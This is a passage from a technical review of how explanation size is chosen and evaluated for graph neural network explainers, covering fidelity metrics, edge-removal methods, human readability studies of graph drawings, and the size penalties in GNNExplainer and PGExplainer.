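| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
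| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Robust Fidelity is almost perfect in seven of the eight rows, and the ordinary scores are often close to useless. But Zheng and colleagues held the share of added edges fixed when they calculated each correlation, so the worse explanations were also smaller, and counting edges would have ranked them perfectly. The test shows that Robust Fidelity is sensitive to missing edges, but not that it can compare a small correct explanation with a large padded one.

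In the Tree-Grid row for GIN, every score ranks the explanations in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this task, although its test accuracy was 97%. It may also be that this GIN doesn't rely on the whole grid, in which case the "correct" ranking wouldn't reflect what the model uses. The problem could be noticed only because the motif was known.

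The choice of $\alpha$ also matters. With GCN on Tree-Cycles, the correlation for Robust Fidelity+ had the wrong sign when $\alpha^+$ exceeded 0.2. The repeated runs made scoring 4 to 17 times slower.

### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) argue in *F-Fidelity* that Robust Fidelity still has two weaknesses. Some models are unreliable even on slightly damaged inputs. Also, deleting a fixed share of an explanation removes more when the explanation is large, so the damage still depends on size.

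F-Fidelity therefore makes two changes. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs from which it has randomly removed up to a share $\beta$ of the elements. The random removals don't depend on any explainer, so one copy can serve for all of them. It then applies the same limit when it scores an explanation. For an input with $N$ elements,

$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha,\; \frac{\beta N}{|S|}\right) \qquad\qquad \alpha^- = \min\left(\alpha,\; \frac{\beta N}{N - |S|}\right)$$

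The defaults are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If an input has 1,000 elements and the explanation has 100, F-Fidelity+ removes 50 of them. If the explanation has 600, it removes 100, whereas Robust Fidelity with the same $\alpha$ would remove 300. For explanations above 20% of the input, the amount of damage no longer changes with size. (The same paper uses the resulting curve to estimate the right explanation size.)

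The reported tests used images, time series and text, not graphs. Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established explainers, added increasing amounts of noise, and checked whether each score ranked the noisier versions lower. They repeated this at 19 sizes, from 5% to 95% of the input. The table gives the average correlation for Fidelity+, where −1 is ideal. ROAR retrains the model without the elements an explainer ranked highest.

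| Data and explainer | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-100), SmoothGrad Squared | −0.36 | −0.54 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Images (CIFAR-100), GradCAM | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.09 | −0.71 |
| Human activity (PAM), Integrated Gradients | −0.88 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Film reviews (SST2), Integrated Gradients | −1.00 | not tested | −1.00 | −0.99 |

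F-Fidelity has a clear advantage over Robust Fidelity only in the GradCAM row, and ordinary fidelity is good enough for the film reviews. The results differ because the image model is more fragile than the text model. Blacking out 10% of the pixels lowered the image model's accuracy from 73% to 42%, while removing 10% of the words lowered the text model's accuracy only from 82% to 80%. This suggests deleting random elements to see how quickly accuracy falls before trusting any fidelity curve.

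F-Fidelity may not work as well on small graphs. p-Dinitrobenzene has 16 bonds, so deleting 10% of them, rounded down, means deleting one. Deleting one bond cannot break both nitro groups, so for the idealised detector the correct four-bond explanation would get an F-Fidelity+ of zero.

Fine-tuning could also train the copy to predict "contains NO₂" from half a nitro group. Nitrobenzene has 14 bonds, and deleting one at random breaks its only nitro group one time in seven, but the training label would stay the same. The image results don't rule this out, because removing a few pixels rarely destroys the object in an image.

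### Retraining and robustness analysis

Amara, El-Assady and Ying's GInX-Eval fine-tunes the GNN separately for each explainer and each size. It deletes an explainer's top 10% of edges from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the GNN on the reduced graphs and records its test error, then repeats this with larger shares. If the error rises, the deleted edges held information that the GNN couldn't recover from the rest.

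By this measure, Amara and colleagues found that five explainers, including GradCAM, Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer, did no better than random deletion. But random deletion was hard to beat, because on every dataset except one it did about as much harm as deleting the correct explanation first. This may be because losing a few edges of a motif is enough to destroy it.

GInX-Eval also points out that some explainers give most edges a weight of exactly zero. Once a cut-off includes more edges than have a positive weight, the extra ones are arbitrary, and any curve over sizes no longer measures the explainer from there on.

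Another weakness of retraining is information leakage. If an explainer deletes a ring from every graph in one class and a house from every graph in the other, the pattern of missing edges may reveal the class. The retrained GNN can then stay accurate even though the explainer removed exactly the right edges. F-Fidelity uses random masks to avoid this.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose OAR ("OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness"), a method that leaves the GNN unchanged. The idea is that if an explanation is right, changes to its complement, the rest of the graph, shouldn't affect the prediction. As *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) describes it, OAR starts from the smallest change to the complement that would alter the prediction. Finding that change is hard, so OAR uses random changes instead and gives less weight to altered graphs that look unlike the original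 data. A simplified version, SimOAR, is much faster, and Fang and colleagues report only a small loss in performance.

OAR changes only the part of the graph outside the explanation, so it tests only one side of the trade-off. An explanation that covers nearly the whole graph leaves almost nothing to change, so a good result is much less informative for a large explanation than for a small one.

### Is the fine-tuned model still the same model?

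A post-hoc explanation describes one trained model, and fine-tuning produces a different one. On BA-HouseGrid, accuracy fell when Amara, El-Assady and Ying deleted edges outside the motif, but deleting them no longer lowered accuracy after fine-tuning. The original GNN may have failed because the inputs were unfamiliar, or it may have relied on some of those edges and learned to do without them during fine-tuning. In the second case, GInX-Eval would have hidden the original model's reliance on those edges.

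They reply that without fine-tuning, one can't separate the loss of information from the change in distribution. That is fair if the question is which edges are informative about the label, but less convincing if the question is which edges this GNN used.

F-Fidelity is easier to defend because its fine-tuning is milder and the same for every explainer. Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the image model's accuracy on undamaged images (from 73.2% to 73.1%), and that the original and the fine-tuned copy mostly made the same predictions. Heat maps of the important regions also looked similar. But accuracy changed more in other models, falling from 50.3% to 46.9% for a vision transformer and rising from 82.2% to 86.4% for a time-series model. Agreement with the original also fell as $\beta$ increased.

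Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two GNNs follow the same rules, since Fontanesi and colleagues showed that GNNs with identical accuracy can follow different ones. Agreement on individual predictions is stronger evidence, but two models can still agree for different reasons. If a GNN tolerates small deletions, Robust Fidelity is the safer choice for explaining that specific GNN, because it does not change the model.

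### What does it mean to remove an edge?

Even with the model and the explanation fixed, a deletion score depends on how one removes an edge. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares two ways. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the GNN recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours. Message suppression leaves the edge in place but sets the message along it to zero.

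The nitrogen in a nitro group has three neighbours, two oxygens and a carbon. Suppose a GNN averages incoming messages, so each counts for one third. Structurally deleting both nitrogen–oxygen bonds removes the oxygens' messages, but it also triples the weight of the carbon's message, from one third to one. Suppressing only the oxygens' messages leaves the carbon's weight at one third. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result in a GNN that adds up its messages, such as GIN.

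They tested this on nine datasets with GIN, GCN and GATv2, a GNN that weights neighbours by attention. For each, they used Integrated Gradients to build two edge rankings, one with structural deletion and one with message suppression. They then scored each ranking under both methods, removing up to half of the edges and taking the area under the resulting curve. With GIN, the two ways of scoring agreed to within rounding error. In nine of the 11 usable combinations of a dataset with GCN or GATv2, each ranking scored better than the other when the evaluation removed edges by the method used to build that ranking. Which of two explainers scores better on a fidelity curve can therefore depend on the removal method the evaluator chooses.

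The problem affects GNNExplainer as well as Integrated Gradients. When Di Mauro and colleagues scored the same GNNExplainer rankings using structural deletion and message suppression, the results differed in seven of the 11 combinations. They don't consider either method correct in general. Structural deletion can create chemically implausible molecules, and message suppression can cause internal computations that never occurred in training. They recommend that researchers state which method they used.

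### Current practice

Many studies still use the ordinary scores. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) notes that evaluations often ignore the change in distribution, and that scores based on logits, a model's raw outputs before they become probabilities, are unreliable across different models because output scales and decision boundaries vary. Logit-based curves from two GNNs are thus hard to compare even at the same size. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reports fidelity but relies mainly on agreement with human-annotated explanations, because low fidelity may only mean that the GNN performs poorly on damaged graphs. Measuring agreement with annotations avoids damaged inputs but assumes that the GNN uses what the annotators marked.

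*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* keeps the ordinary fidelity scores and uses them only to compare explainers under the same removal procedure. This is reasonable at a fixed size, because the same amount of the graph is missing for every explainer. It isn't completely fair, because a few scattered edges may differ more from the graphs the GNN was trained on than a connected piece of the same size does.

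Comparisons between sizes don't have this protection. For example, the average that Chen and colleagues report for EiG-Search combines scores for fragments that keep half of the graph with scores for fragments that keep a tenth. A random baseline at each size would at least show how much of a curve's shape comes from damage alone.

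## What makes a larger explanation harder to read, and what has been tested on people?

Fidelity scores don't measure the other side of the trade-off, how easily a person can read the explanation, and researchers who build GNN explainers seldom measure it. Yuan and colleagues consider SubgraphX's extra running time acceptable partly because they regard its explanations as "more human-intelligible". *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2024) criticises the field for relying on scores like fidelity and ignoring the people who receive the explanations. Most of the evidence on size and readability comes from research on graph drawing, where experiments with human readers go back to the 1990s.

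### What makes a graph hard to read

More nodes and edges give a reader more to look at, but how much this matters depends on the task. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveys 152 experiments on reading graphs and cites a test in which a larger display showed people 20 times as much data. Searching and comparing took three times as long, but accuracy fell only from 95% to 92%. Those tasks were simpler than reading a network, and according to the survey, the result may not hold when people have to follow connections.

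More edges make a graph harder to read even if the number of nodes stays the same. One experiment in the survey used two graphs with 1,000 nodes each, one with 1,485 edges and the other with 2,488. People took longer and made significantly more errors on the graph with more edges. Extra edges also tend to cross, which makes individual lines harder to follow. A dense neighbourhood in a social network can't be drawn without crossings, unlike a molecule such as p-dinitrobenzene. Habibi and colleagues point out that layout can also make explanations hard to compare, because two drawings of the same subgraph can look quite different.

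It's less clear how much disconnected pieces make an explanation harder to read. SubgraphX keeps its subgraphs connected for the reader's sake, but it would take an experiment to tell whether this helps readers more than the extra connecting edges distract them. For p-dinitrobenzene, a simple alternative is to highlight both nitro groups on a drawing of the whole molecule, but that wouldn't work for a neighbourhood of 2,000 web pages.

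Even a two-node explanation can be a lot to read if its nodes have many attributes, which counts of nodes and edges leave out. An atom needs only a one- or two-letter label, but each paper in one version of the Cora dataset has 1,433 features. In *GNNXEMPLAR*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) ask how anyone could draw even a 128-number feature vector inside a picture of a subgraph.

Finally, a reader who recognises a motif has less to take in. According to a well-known rule of thumb from the psychologist George Miller, working memory holds about seven items, plus or minus two. Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, cite it as their reason for showing readers seven nodes and seven features. But Miller's items were "chunks", units that the person already knows. A chemist may see p-dinitrobenzene as three chunks, a ring and two nitro groups, while someone without any chemistry sees 16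 atoms and 16 bonds. (Neither has to memorise the molecule while looking at it, so the rule is a loose guide at best.)

Removing edges can make an explanation harder to read. The three-bond explanation of p-dinitrobenzene contains one nitro group and half of the other. It is smaller than the four-bond explanation, which contains both groups, but a chemist would probably find the broken group more puzzling than a second complete one. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) forbids cycles in explanations to avoid circular reasoning, such as "Alice is a database researcher because she cited Bob, who is one because he cited Alice". That makes sense for citations, but in chemistry the same rule would prevent an explainer from ever showing a complete carbon ring.

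### The sizes at which people begin to fail

Most drawings of graphs are node-link diagrams, with nodes as dots and edges as lines. The main alternative is an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and a mark wherever an edge joins two of them. Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, compared the two on seven tasks. On graphs with more than 20 nodes, people did better with the matrix on most tasks. The exception was finding a path between two nodes, where node-link diagrams were consistently better.

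The graphs were random, with three sizes and three densities. As Fekete (2014), in *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs*, summarises the experiment, the other tasks were estimating the number of nodes and of edges, finding the best-connected node, finding a node by name, checking whether two nodes are joined, and finding a common neighbour. The density levels were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale that the 2018 survey gives as

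$$\sqrt{\frac{|E|}{|V|^2}}$$

for $|V|$ nodes and $|E|$ edges. With 20 nodes, these levels correspond to 16, 64 and 144 edges. p-Dinitrobenzene scores 0.25, close to the sparsest level, and has fewer than 20 nodes, so it falls where node-link diagrams did well.

The 20-node figure marks the size at which another kind of picture starts to work better, not a limit on what people can understand. It comes from an experiment in which participants could highlight a node's neighbours by pointing at it, which a printed explanation doesn't allow.

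Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, tested how large a graph can get before people struggle to find paths in it. They showed 22 people with a background in computer science 42 node-link diagrams, with 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. Participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and count the nodes along it. They could answer "unsure", and they couldn't interact with the drawing. The table shows the smallest graphs on which more than half of the answers were wrong or "unsure".

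| Edges per node | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

With six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, people answered correctly about 17% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among the six possible answers.

Yoghourdjian and colleagues measured how hard each graph was by combining accuracy, response time and participants' difficulty ratings into one score. The number of nodes, the number of edges and a measure of crossings over the whole drawing each explained 70% of the variation in this score. Together, the number of nodes and a measure of crossings explained 84%, so crossings account for some difficulty that the number of nodes doesn't.

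Response time alone would have been a misleading measure of difficulty. With six edges per node, people didn't take longer on larger graphs, probably because they quickly saw that the task was too hard and chose "unsure". Pupil dilation and most measures of brain activity first rose with difficulty and then fell, which Yoghourdjian and colleagues also attribute to people giving up. A fast answer about a large explanation may therefore just mean that the reader gave up.

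### How far this carries over to explanations

These results are most useful for ruling out very large explanations. GNNExplainer's subgraphs on WikiCS average nearly 2,000 nodes, which makes them far larger than any graph people could trace paths through in the path-finding test. Grouping nodes might make the drawing easier to read, but the reader would then see a summary of the explanation.

These results provide much less evidence about small explanations. The smallest graph in the path-finding experiment had 25 nodes and 50 edges, more than most budgets allow, so the experiment didn't test whether 12 edges are noticeably harder to read than six, the range in which Verma and colleagues compared explainers. The causes of difficulty may also differ in small graphs. Ware and colleagues ran an earlier path-finding study with sparse 42-node graphs, in which 93% of answers were correct. The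 length and straightness of the path mattered most, and the total number of crossings was a poor predictor of difficulty. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suspect that in an easy graph people find the path quickly and hardly look at the rest. If so, the number of elements may be a weaker guide to difficulty for a small explanation than for a large one.

The graphs were also more tangled than many explanations. One with 25 nodes and 50 edges had 57 edge crossings, while a molecule has roughly one bond per atom and usually no crossings, so a limit of 50 or 100 nodes may be too low for molecules. But the same limit may be too high for a lay reader looking at a citation network, because the participants knew what a shortest path was and the nodes they saw had no attributes to read.

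The tasks also differ from reading an explanation. Tracing a path resembles checking how a piece of evidence connects to the target node, but a reader also has to judge whether the evidence makes sense, and none of these experiments tested that. The survey's other experiments don't fill the gap either, since three quarters of them used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges, and few varied the size much. Many used exactly 20, 50 or 100 nodes, and the survey suggests that researchers chose these round numbers arbitrarily.

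### What sparsity leaves out

The table shows that two explanations with the same sparsity can differ greatly in how much there is to read. The Cora and WikiCS sizes are estimates, obtained by doubling the sizes of Baghershahi and colleagues' half-neighbourhood subgraphs. The NBA graph, which Cedro and Martens use, links basketball players who interact on Twitter.

| Input graph | Nodes | Nodes left at a sparsity of 0.9 | Sparsity needed to leave seven |
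|---|---|---|---|
| p-Dinitrobenzene | 16 | 1.6 | 0.56 |
| Average Cora neighbourhood | 37 | 4 | 0.81 |
| NBA players | 400 | 40 | 0.98 |
| Average WikiCS neighbourhood | 1,990 | 199 | 0.996 |

At a sparsity of 0.9, the explanation of p-dinitrobenzene is too small to show a nitro group, while the one for WikiCS has more nodes than the largest graph in the path-finding experiment. Someone who saw only the sparsity would think they were equally readable. The average sparsity over a dataset can hide similar differences if the graphs vary a lot in size.

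Reporting the number of nodes would be a clear improvement, but it wouldn't show how they are connected. Ten nodes joined in a chain have nine edges and can be drawn without crossings, while ten nodes all joined to each other have the same node sparsity but 45 edges and at least 60 crossings in any drawing. Counting edges would separate these two, but the count is the same for four bonds that form two familiar groups and four scattered across a molecule. A more informative report would give the numbers of nodes, edges and separate pieces, and list the attributes the reader also has to look at.

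### Do people accept small but unfaithful explanations?

Liu and colleagues tested GNN explanations on people directly. They wanted to know how acceptance depends on "simulatability" and "counterfactual relevance". Simulatability combines simplicity with faithfulness, which they measure as

$$\nu(S) = -\left[D_{KL}(p_G \,\|\, p_S) + D_{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_G)\right]$$

where $p_G$ and $p_S$ are the GNN's class probabilities for the whole graph and for the explanation. The best possible value is zero. For counterfactual relevance, they delete part of the explanation and divide the change in $\nu$ by the size of the deleted part. A small deletion with a large effect therefore scores highest.

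They chose five papers from Cora and made two explanation subgraphs for each, one with high simulatability and one with low, for ten cases in total. Each case showed the original graph, the explanation and two versions of the explanation with different parts deleted, along with histograms of the GNN's class probabilities for each graph. Ten subjects answered four questions per case on a 5-point scale, including how far they would accept the explanation's probabilities in place of the original ones.

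Subjects accepted explanations with low simulatability much less than those with high simulatability (t = −6.4), although a few still gave them a 4 or a 5. When simulatability was high, high counterfactual relevance raised acceptance further. Subjects also found a part more convincing as "the cause" of the prediction if deleting it had a large effect.

The high and low groups differed in faithfulness, while all the subgraphs were small, connected and free of cycles, with a cap on the number of nodes. The result therefore isn't evidence that people prefer smaller explanations. If anything, it suggests that subgraphs can be cut too far, because readers may reject a small one that no longer reproduces the prediction.

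This result may reflect how well people compare histograms more than how well they read subgraphs, because subjects could see from the histograms whether two predictions matched without studying the graphs. The 100 acceptance ratings also came from only ten people, and ratings by the same person tend to be related, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the certainty. Still, the effect is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance.

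### Pictures, text or both

Armgaan and colleagues came closer to testing size. They asked 60 people with some knowledge of machine learning whether they preferred a text or a subgraph as an explanation of how a GNN recognises a class. These were global explanations, which describe a whole class rather than one prediction. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers left node features out of the text, since the subgraph couldn't show them. Each person answered five questions, and together they chose text in 200 of the 300 comparisons. Forty-five people chose text more often, and the other 15 chose subgraphs.

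For the third question, Armgaan and colleagues picked a small, simple subgraph to check that people weren't choosing text out of habit. Here 36 people preferred the text and 24 preferred the subgraph, which isn't a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0775). On each of the other four questions, between 38 and 43 people preferred the text, and each result was significant.

The results give only weak support to the idea that subgraphs compare well with text as long as they are small. The third question, which showed the small subgraph, differed by only two votes from the fifth, where 38 people chose text, and a majority preferred text in both. Only one question used a small subgraph, so anything else unusual about that explanation could have caused the difference. Participants also reported only which format they preferred, and nobody checked whether they had understood the model.

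Cedro and Martens asked 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to rate three formats: GNNExplainer's subgraph with a list of important features, a narrative that a language model wrote from this output, and both together. Each participant saw all three formats for a graph of basketball players and for a graph of films, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with eight statements. The table shows the average ratings for four of the statements.

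| Statement | Subgraph and features | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Increased my trust | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Suitable for telling others | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The narrative alone scored significantly higher than the subgraph on four of the eight statements, including the one about being understandable (p = 0.004). The combination scored higher than the subgraph on all eight. When asked directly, 19 of the 20 participants said the narratives were a useful addition.

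Every subgraph was limited to seven nodes, so this study doesn't compare sizes either. It suggests that a small subgraph isn't automatically clear, since the subgraph with a feature list was rated only 3.3 for understandability, a little above "neither agree nor disagree". The combined format contained the most material and had the highest ratings, so adding to an explanation can help if the addition tells readers what they are looking at.

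High ratings don't mean that people understood the GNN better, though. One narrative explains a predicted high salary partly by stating that small forwards, "known for their versatile roles on the court", often earn more. GNNExplainer had ranked the position as important, but the language model supplied the reason, which can make the explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

Experts may also want more detail than a minimal subgraph gives them. Habibi and colleagues describe a study of DrugExplorer, a system that shows GNN explanations to specialists looking for new uses for existing drugs. The specialists asked for more specific details and found the system's abstractions unhelpful because they didn't match how the specialists usually reason.

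### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied only the size of a GNN explanation and measured how accurately or quickly people understood it. Some studies exclude the question by design. In *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, a 2024 paper on models that answer questions about images, participants compared pairs of explanations of the same size and were told not to judge whether an explanation had too many nodes. This is a sensible way to compare explainers, but it can't show which size people read best.

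Other studies favor short explanations in their instructions. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) showed participants sentences from film reviews as graphs of words and asked them to pick the best explanation of each sentence's sentiment. The instructions said that a good explanation should be concise as well as informative, so any participants who chose short explanations may only have been following the instructions.

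A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. A researcher could cut one explainer's ranking of the edges at, say, 4, 8, 16 and 32 edges and draw every version in the same layout. Readers would predict what the GNN does when a particular edge is removed, and their predictions could be checked against its output. Suitable measures would be correct answers, response times and eye movements, which Pohl, Schmitt and Diehl (2009) used in *Comparing the Readability of Graph Layouts using Eyetracking and Task-oriented Analysis* to compare three ways of laying out a graph. If the graphs were molecules, the test would need both chemists and lay readers, because the best size may be quite different for people who recognise a nitro group and people who don't.

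## How do explanation methods set the size?

The whole input graph always preserves the prediction, so an explainer also needs a way to keep the explanation small. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) lists 12 methods that learn to generate explanations. Nine limit size directly, and one of those nine also limits information. Most designs in use today come from papers published between about 2019 and 2022. They differ mainly in whether the user sets a number of edges, a penalty per edge or a level of fidelity.

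### A limit that turns into a penalty

GNNExplainer starts from a hard limit, which it adds to the mutual-information objective given earlier:

$$\max_{S}\; MI(Y, S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S| \le K_M$$

There are too many subgraphs to try, so Ying and colleagues treat the explanation as a random graph in which each edge appears independently with its own probability. Averaging the GNN's output over all such graphs would still take too long, so they run the GNN once, with the probabilities as the weights of a soft mask. This shortcut is mathematically justified only if the objective is convex. They acknowledge that the objective isn't convex for a neural network, but report that the method often finds good explanations anyway.

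The shortcut can change the answer a lot. Suppose each bond of p-dinitrobenzene has a probability of one half. The idealised NO₂ detector outputs "yes" for 44% of the resulting random subgraphs, since each nitro group is intact in a quarter of them. A GNN's output for a single molecule with all 16 bonds weighted by one half need not be close to 0.44.

With the penalties included, the explainer then minimises

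$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid w) + \lambda \sum_e w_e + \gamma \sum_e h(w_e)$$

$$h(w) = -w\log w - (1-w)\log(1-w)$$

where $w_e$ is the weight of edge *e* and $\hat{y}$ is the class that the GNN originally predicted. The limit $K_M$ has disappeared from the formula. In its place is a price, $\lambda$, for each unit of edge weight.

The last term is an entropy computed for each edge separately, unlike the one that *Zorro* uses to measure size. It is largest at a weight of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. A mask with a weight of 1 on every bond therefore has zero entropy here, but the highest possible entropy by *Zorro*'s measure. The term pushes each weight toward 0 or 1, whichever is closer, so it lowers a weight of 0.1 but raises a weight of 0.6, and the mask does not necessarily get smaller. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) shows that the term can also have very little effect.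 If the rest of the objective already pushes a weight in one direction, the entropy term only speeds up the move to 0 or 1.

The same two penalties are still in use. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains GNNs that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, uses a size penalty to limit the number of high-scoring edges and an entropy penalty to push the weights close to 0 or 1.

### What a price per bond does

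The three explanations of p-dinitrobenzene from the earlier example, with two, four and eight bonds, had Fidelity− scores of 0.05, 0.01 and 0. Suppose an explainer picks the one with the lowest Fidelity− + λ*k*, where *k* is the number of bonds.

| Bonds kept | Fidelity− | Total, λ = 0.001 | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.052 | **0.070** | 0.110 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.014 | **0.050** | 0.130 |
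| 8 | 0.00 | 0.008 | **0.080** | 0.240 |

The explainer returns eight bonds at the lowest λ, four at the middle value and two at the highest. Extra bonds are worth including only if they lower Fidelity− by more than λ per bond. Going from four bonds to eight lowers it by 0.01, or 0.0025 per bond, so the explainer returns four bonds rather than eight once λ exceeds 0.0025. The second nitro group lowers it by 0.04 for two bonds, or 0.02 per bond, so the explainer drops that group once λ exceeds 0.02. If the GNN gives "contains NO₂" a probability of 0.10 for an empty graph, as assumed earlier, the best explanation has no bonds once λ exceeds 0.4.

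The explanation may leave out the second group because the objective measures only sufficiency, and one group is nearly sufficient by itself. Replacing Fidelity− with a deletion score wouldn't reliably help, because the smallest explanation that scores well might then be half of each group.

A single λ also gives different sizes on different graphs. A second molecule might also have two nitro groups, but the GNN might be slightly more confident with only one of them than it is with one group of p-dinitrobenzene. If Fidelity− is 0.02 with one group and 0.01 with both, adding the second group lowers it by only 0.005 per bond. At λ = 0.01, the explainer would return both groups for p-dinitrobenzene but only one for this molecule, although the detector treats the groups in the same way. A reader comparing the two explanations could easily conclude that the second molecule's other group didn't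 matter.

This flexibility can be useful, since a graph with more evidence worth showing can get a larger explanation. But there are sizes that no price can produce. Suppose three bonds, one complete group and half of the other, have a Fidelity− of 0.045. Three bonds beat two only if λ is below 0.005, and they beat four only if λ is above 0.035, so no λ returns three. A hard limit of three bonds would return them, because 0.045 is better than 0.05. (For this molecule that is no great loss.)

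GNNExplainer's objective uses a logarithm instead of Fidelity−, which moves the two crossing points only slightly, to 0.0026 and 0.022. Ying and colleagues set λ to 0.005 in all their experiments. That value lies between the crossing points, so it would select the four bonds here if all weights were 0 or 1. But in a neighbourhood with hundreds of links, each link may contribute less than 0.005 on its own, and the penalty would push all the weights down together until the prediction began to get worse.

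Lower weights also make the input less like the graphs the GNN was trained on. Zhang and colleagues cite *On Regularization for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of these penalties, among works that criticise explainers for producing out-of-distribution explanations. A penalty can contribute to this problem during optimisation, before anyone cuts the mask. The GNN's response to low-weight edges then affects which edges keep their weight.

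### How the final cut can override the penalty

GNNExplainer returns to its size limit, $K_M$, after the optimisation. According to the appendix, Ying and colleagues looked for the highest threshold that left an explanation "at least of size $K_M$", keeping all tied edges. This makes $K_M$ a lower limit, although the main text introduces it as an upper one. For graph classification, they also kept only the largest connected component.

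The result of this procedure can depend on whether $K_M$ counts atoms or bonds. The invented mask from earlier has weights of 0.9 on the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds, 0.6 on the two carbon–nitrogen bonds and 0.1 on the other ten. Suppose $K_M$ is 4. A threshold of 0.9 leaves two separate nitro groups, each with three atoms and two bonds, so neither is large enough. A threshold of 0.6 adds a carbon to each, making four atoms and three bonds. If $K_M$ counts atoms, the search stops there and returns one of the two groups with its carbon. If it counts bonds, three aren't enough, and the next threshold, 0.1, adds the other ten bonds, so the explanation is the whole molecule.

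The penalty weight λ was the same in both cases. It influences the order of the edges, but $K_M$ and the rules for ties and connected pieces determine how many edges the reader sees. Ying and colleagues set $K_M$ to the size of the planted motif on synthetic data and to 10 on real data, so the sizes of the explanations they drew are not evidence that the penalty produces a good size.

A later cut can't fully undo the penalty either. If λ is so high that the optimisation keeps one nitro group and pushes the weights of the other 14 bonds to nearly zero, keeping the top four bonds adds two of those 14. They might be the other nitro group's bonds, but the differences between such small weights may just be artefacts of the optimisation, so a cut that keeps the right number of bonds may still miss the right ones.

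Self-explaining GNNs have the same two stages. According to Azzolin and colleagues, many train with a sparsity penalty or a limit on information, then use a threshold or a top-*k* cut to turn edge scores into a subgraph. Because the classifier receives only the subgraph, this second step can change the prediction as well as the explanation.

### Learned probabilities and a budget

GNNExplainer has to optimise a new mask for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead trained one neural network to score edges across many graphs. This explainer, PGExplainer, takes the GNN's final vectors for an edge's two endpoints and computes a number $\omega$, which corresponds to a probability $\theta$ of including the edge:

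$$\omega = \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

To train the network, PGExplainer samples a weight for each edge,

$$\hat{e} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the function that squashes any number to between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. If $\omega$ is 2.2, the edge has a probability of 0.9. At a very low temperature its sampled weight is almost exactly 1 in nine draws out of ten and almost exactly 0 in the tenth. The GNN then sees something close to whole edges, unlike the half-bonds GNNExplainer may give it, and the sampling is still smooth enough for gradient descent.

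Luo and colleagues say their size penalty "penalizes all edge weights", so they presumably mean it to apply to the weights themselves. The published formula is confusing because it sums the absolute values of the $\omega$s instead. That would push every $\omega$ towards 0, which means a probability of 0.5. The expected explanation for p-dinitrobenzene would then have eight bonds, however large the penalty's coefficient.

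For users who know how large an explanation they want, they offer a budget term:

$$R_b = \max\left(0,\; \sum_e \hat{e}_e - B\right)$$

The penalty is zero while the mask's total weight is within the budget *B*, and it grows in proportion to any excess. The invented mask has a total weight of 5.8, so its penalty is 1.8 with a budget of four bonds and zero with a budget of six. Unlike a constant penalty on every unit of weight, the budget does not favor dropping the second nitro group as long as both groups fit.

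But an explainer can exceed this limit if the prediction improves enough to outweigh the penalty. It can also meet the limit without singling out any bonds, because a weight of 0.25 on each of the 16 bonds adds up to four. The entropy term is needed to discourage this by penalizing weights between 0 and 1.

Luo and colleagues left the budget out of their main experiments to keep the comparison with GNNExplainer fair. Their drawings show the top *K* edges, with *K* equal to the motif's size on synthetic data and 10 on the molecules, as in GNNExplainer. Their main score is the AUC, which doesn't require choosing a size. It can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the motif. An explainer can therefore have a perfect AUC without indicating where the motif ends. PGExplainer's improvement of up to 24.7% on this score is evidence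 that it ranks edges better, but doesn't show that it finds a better size.

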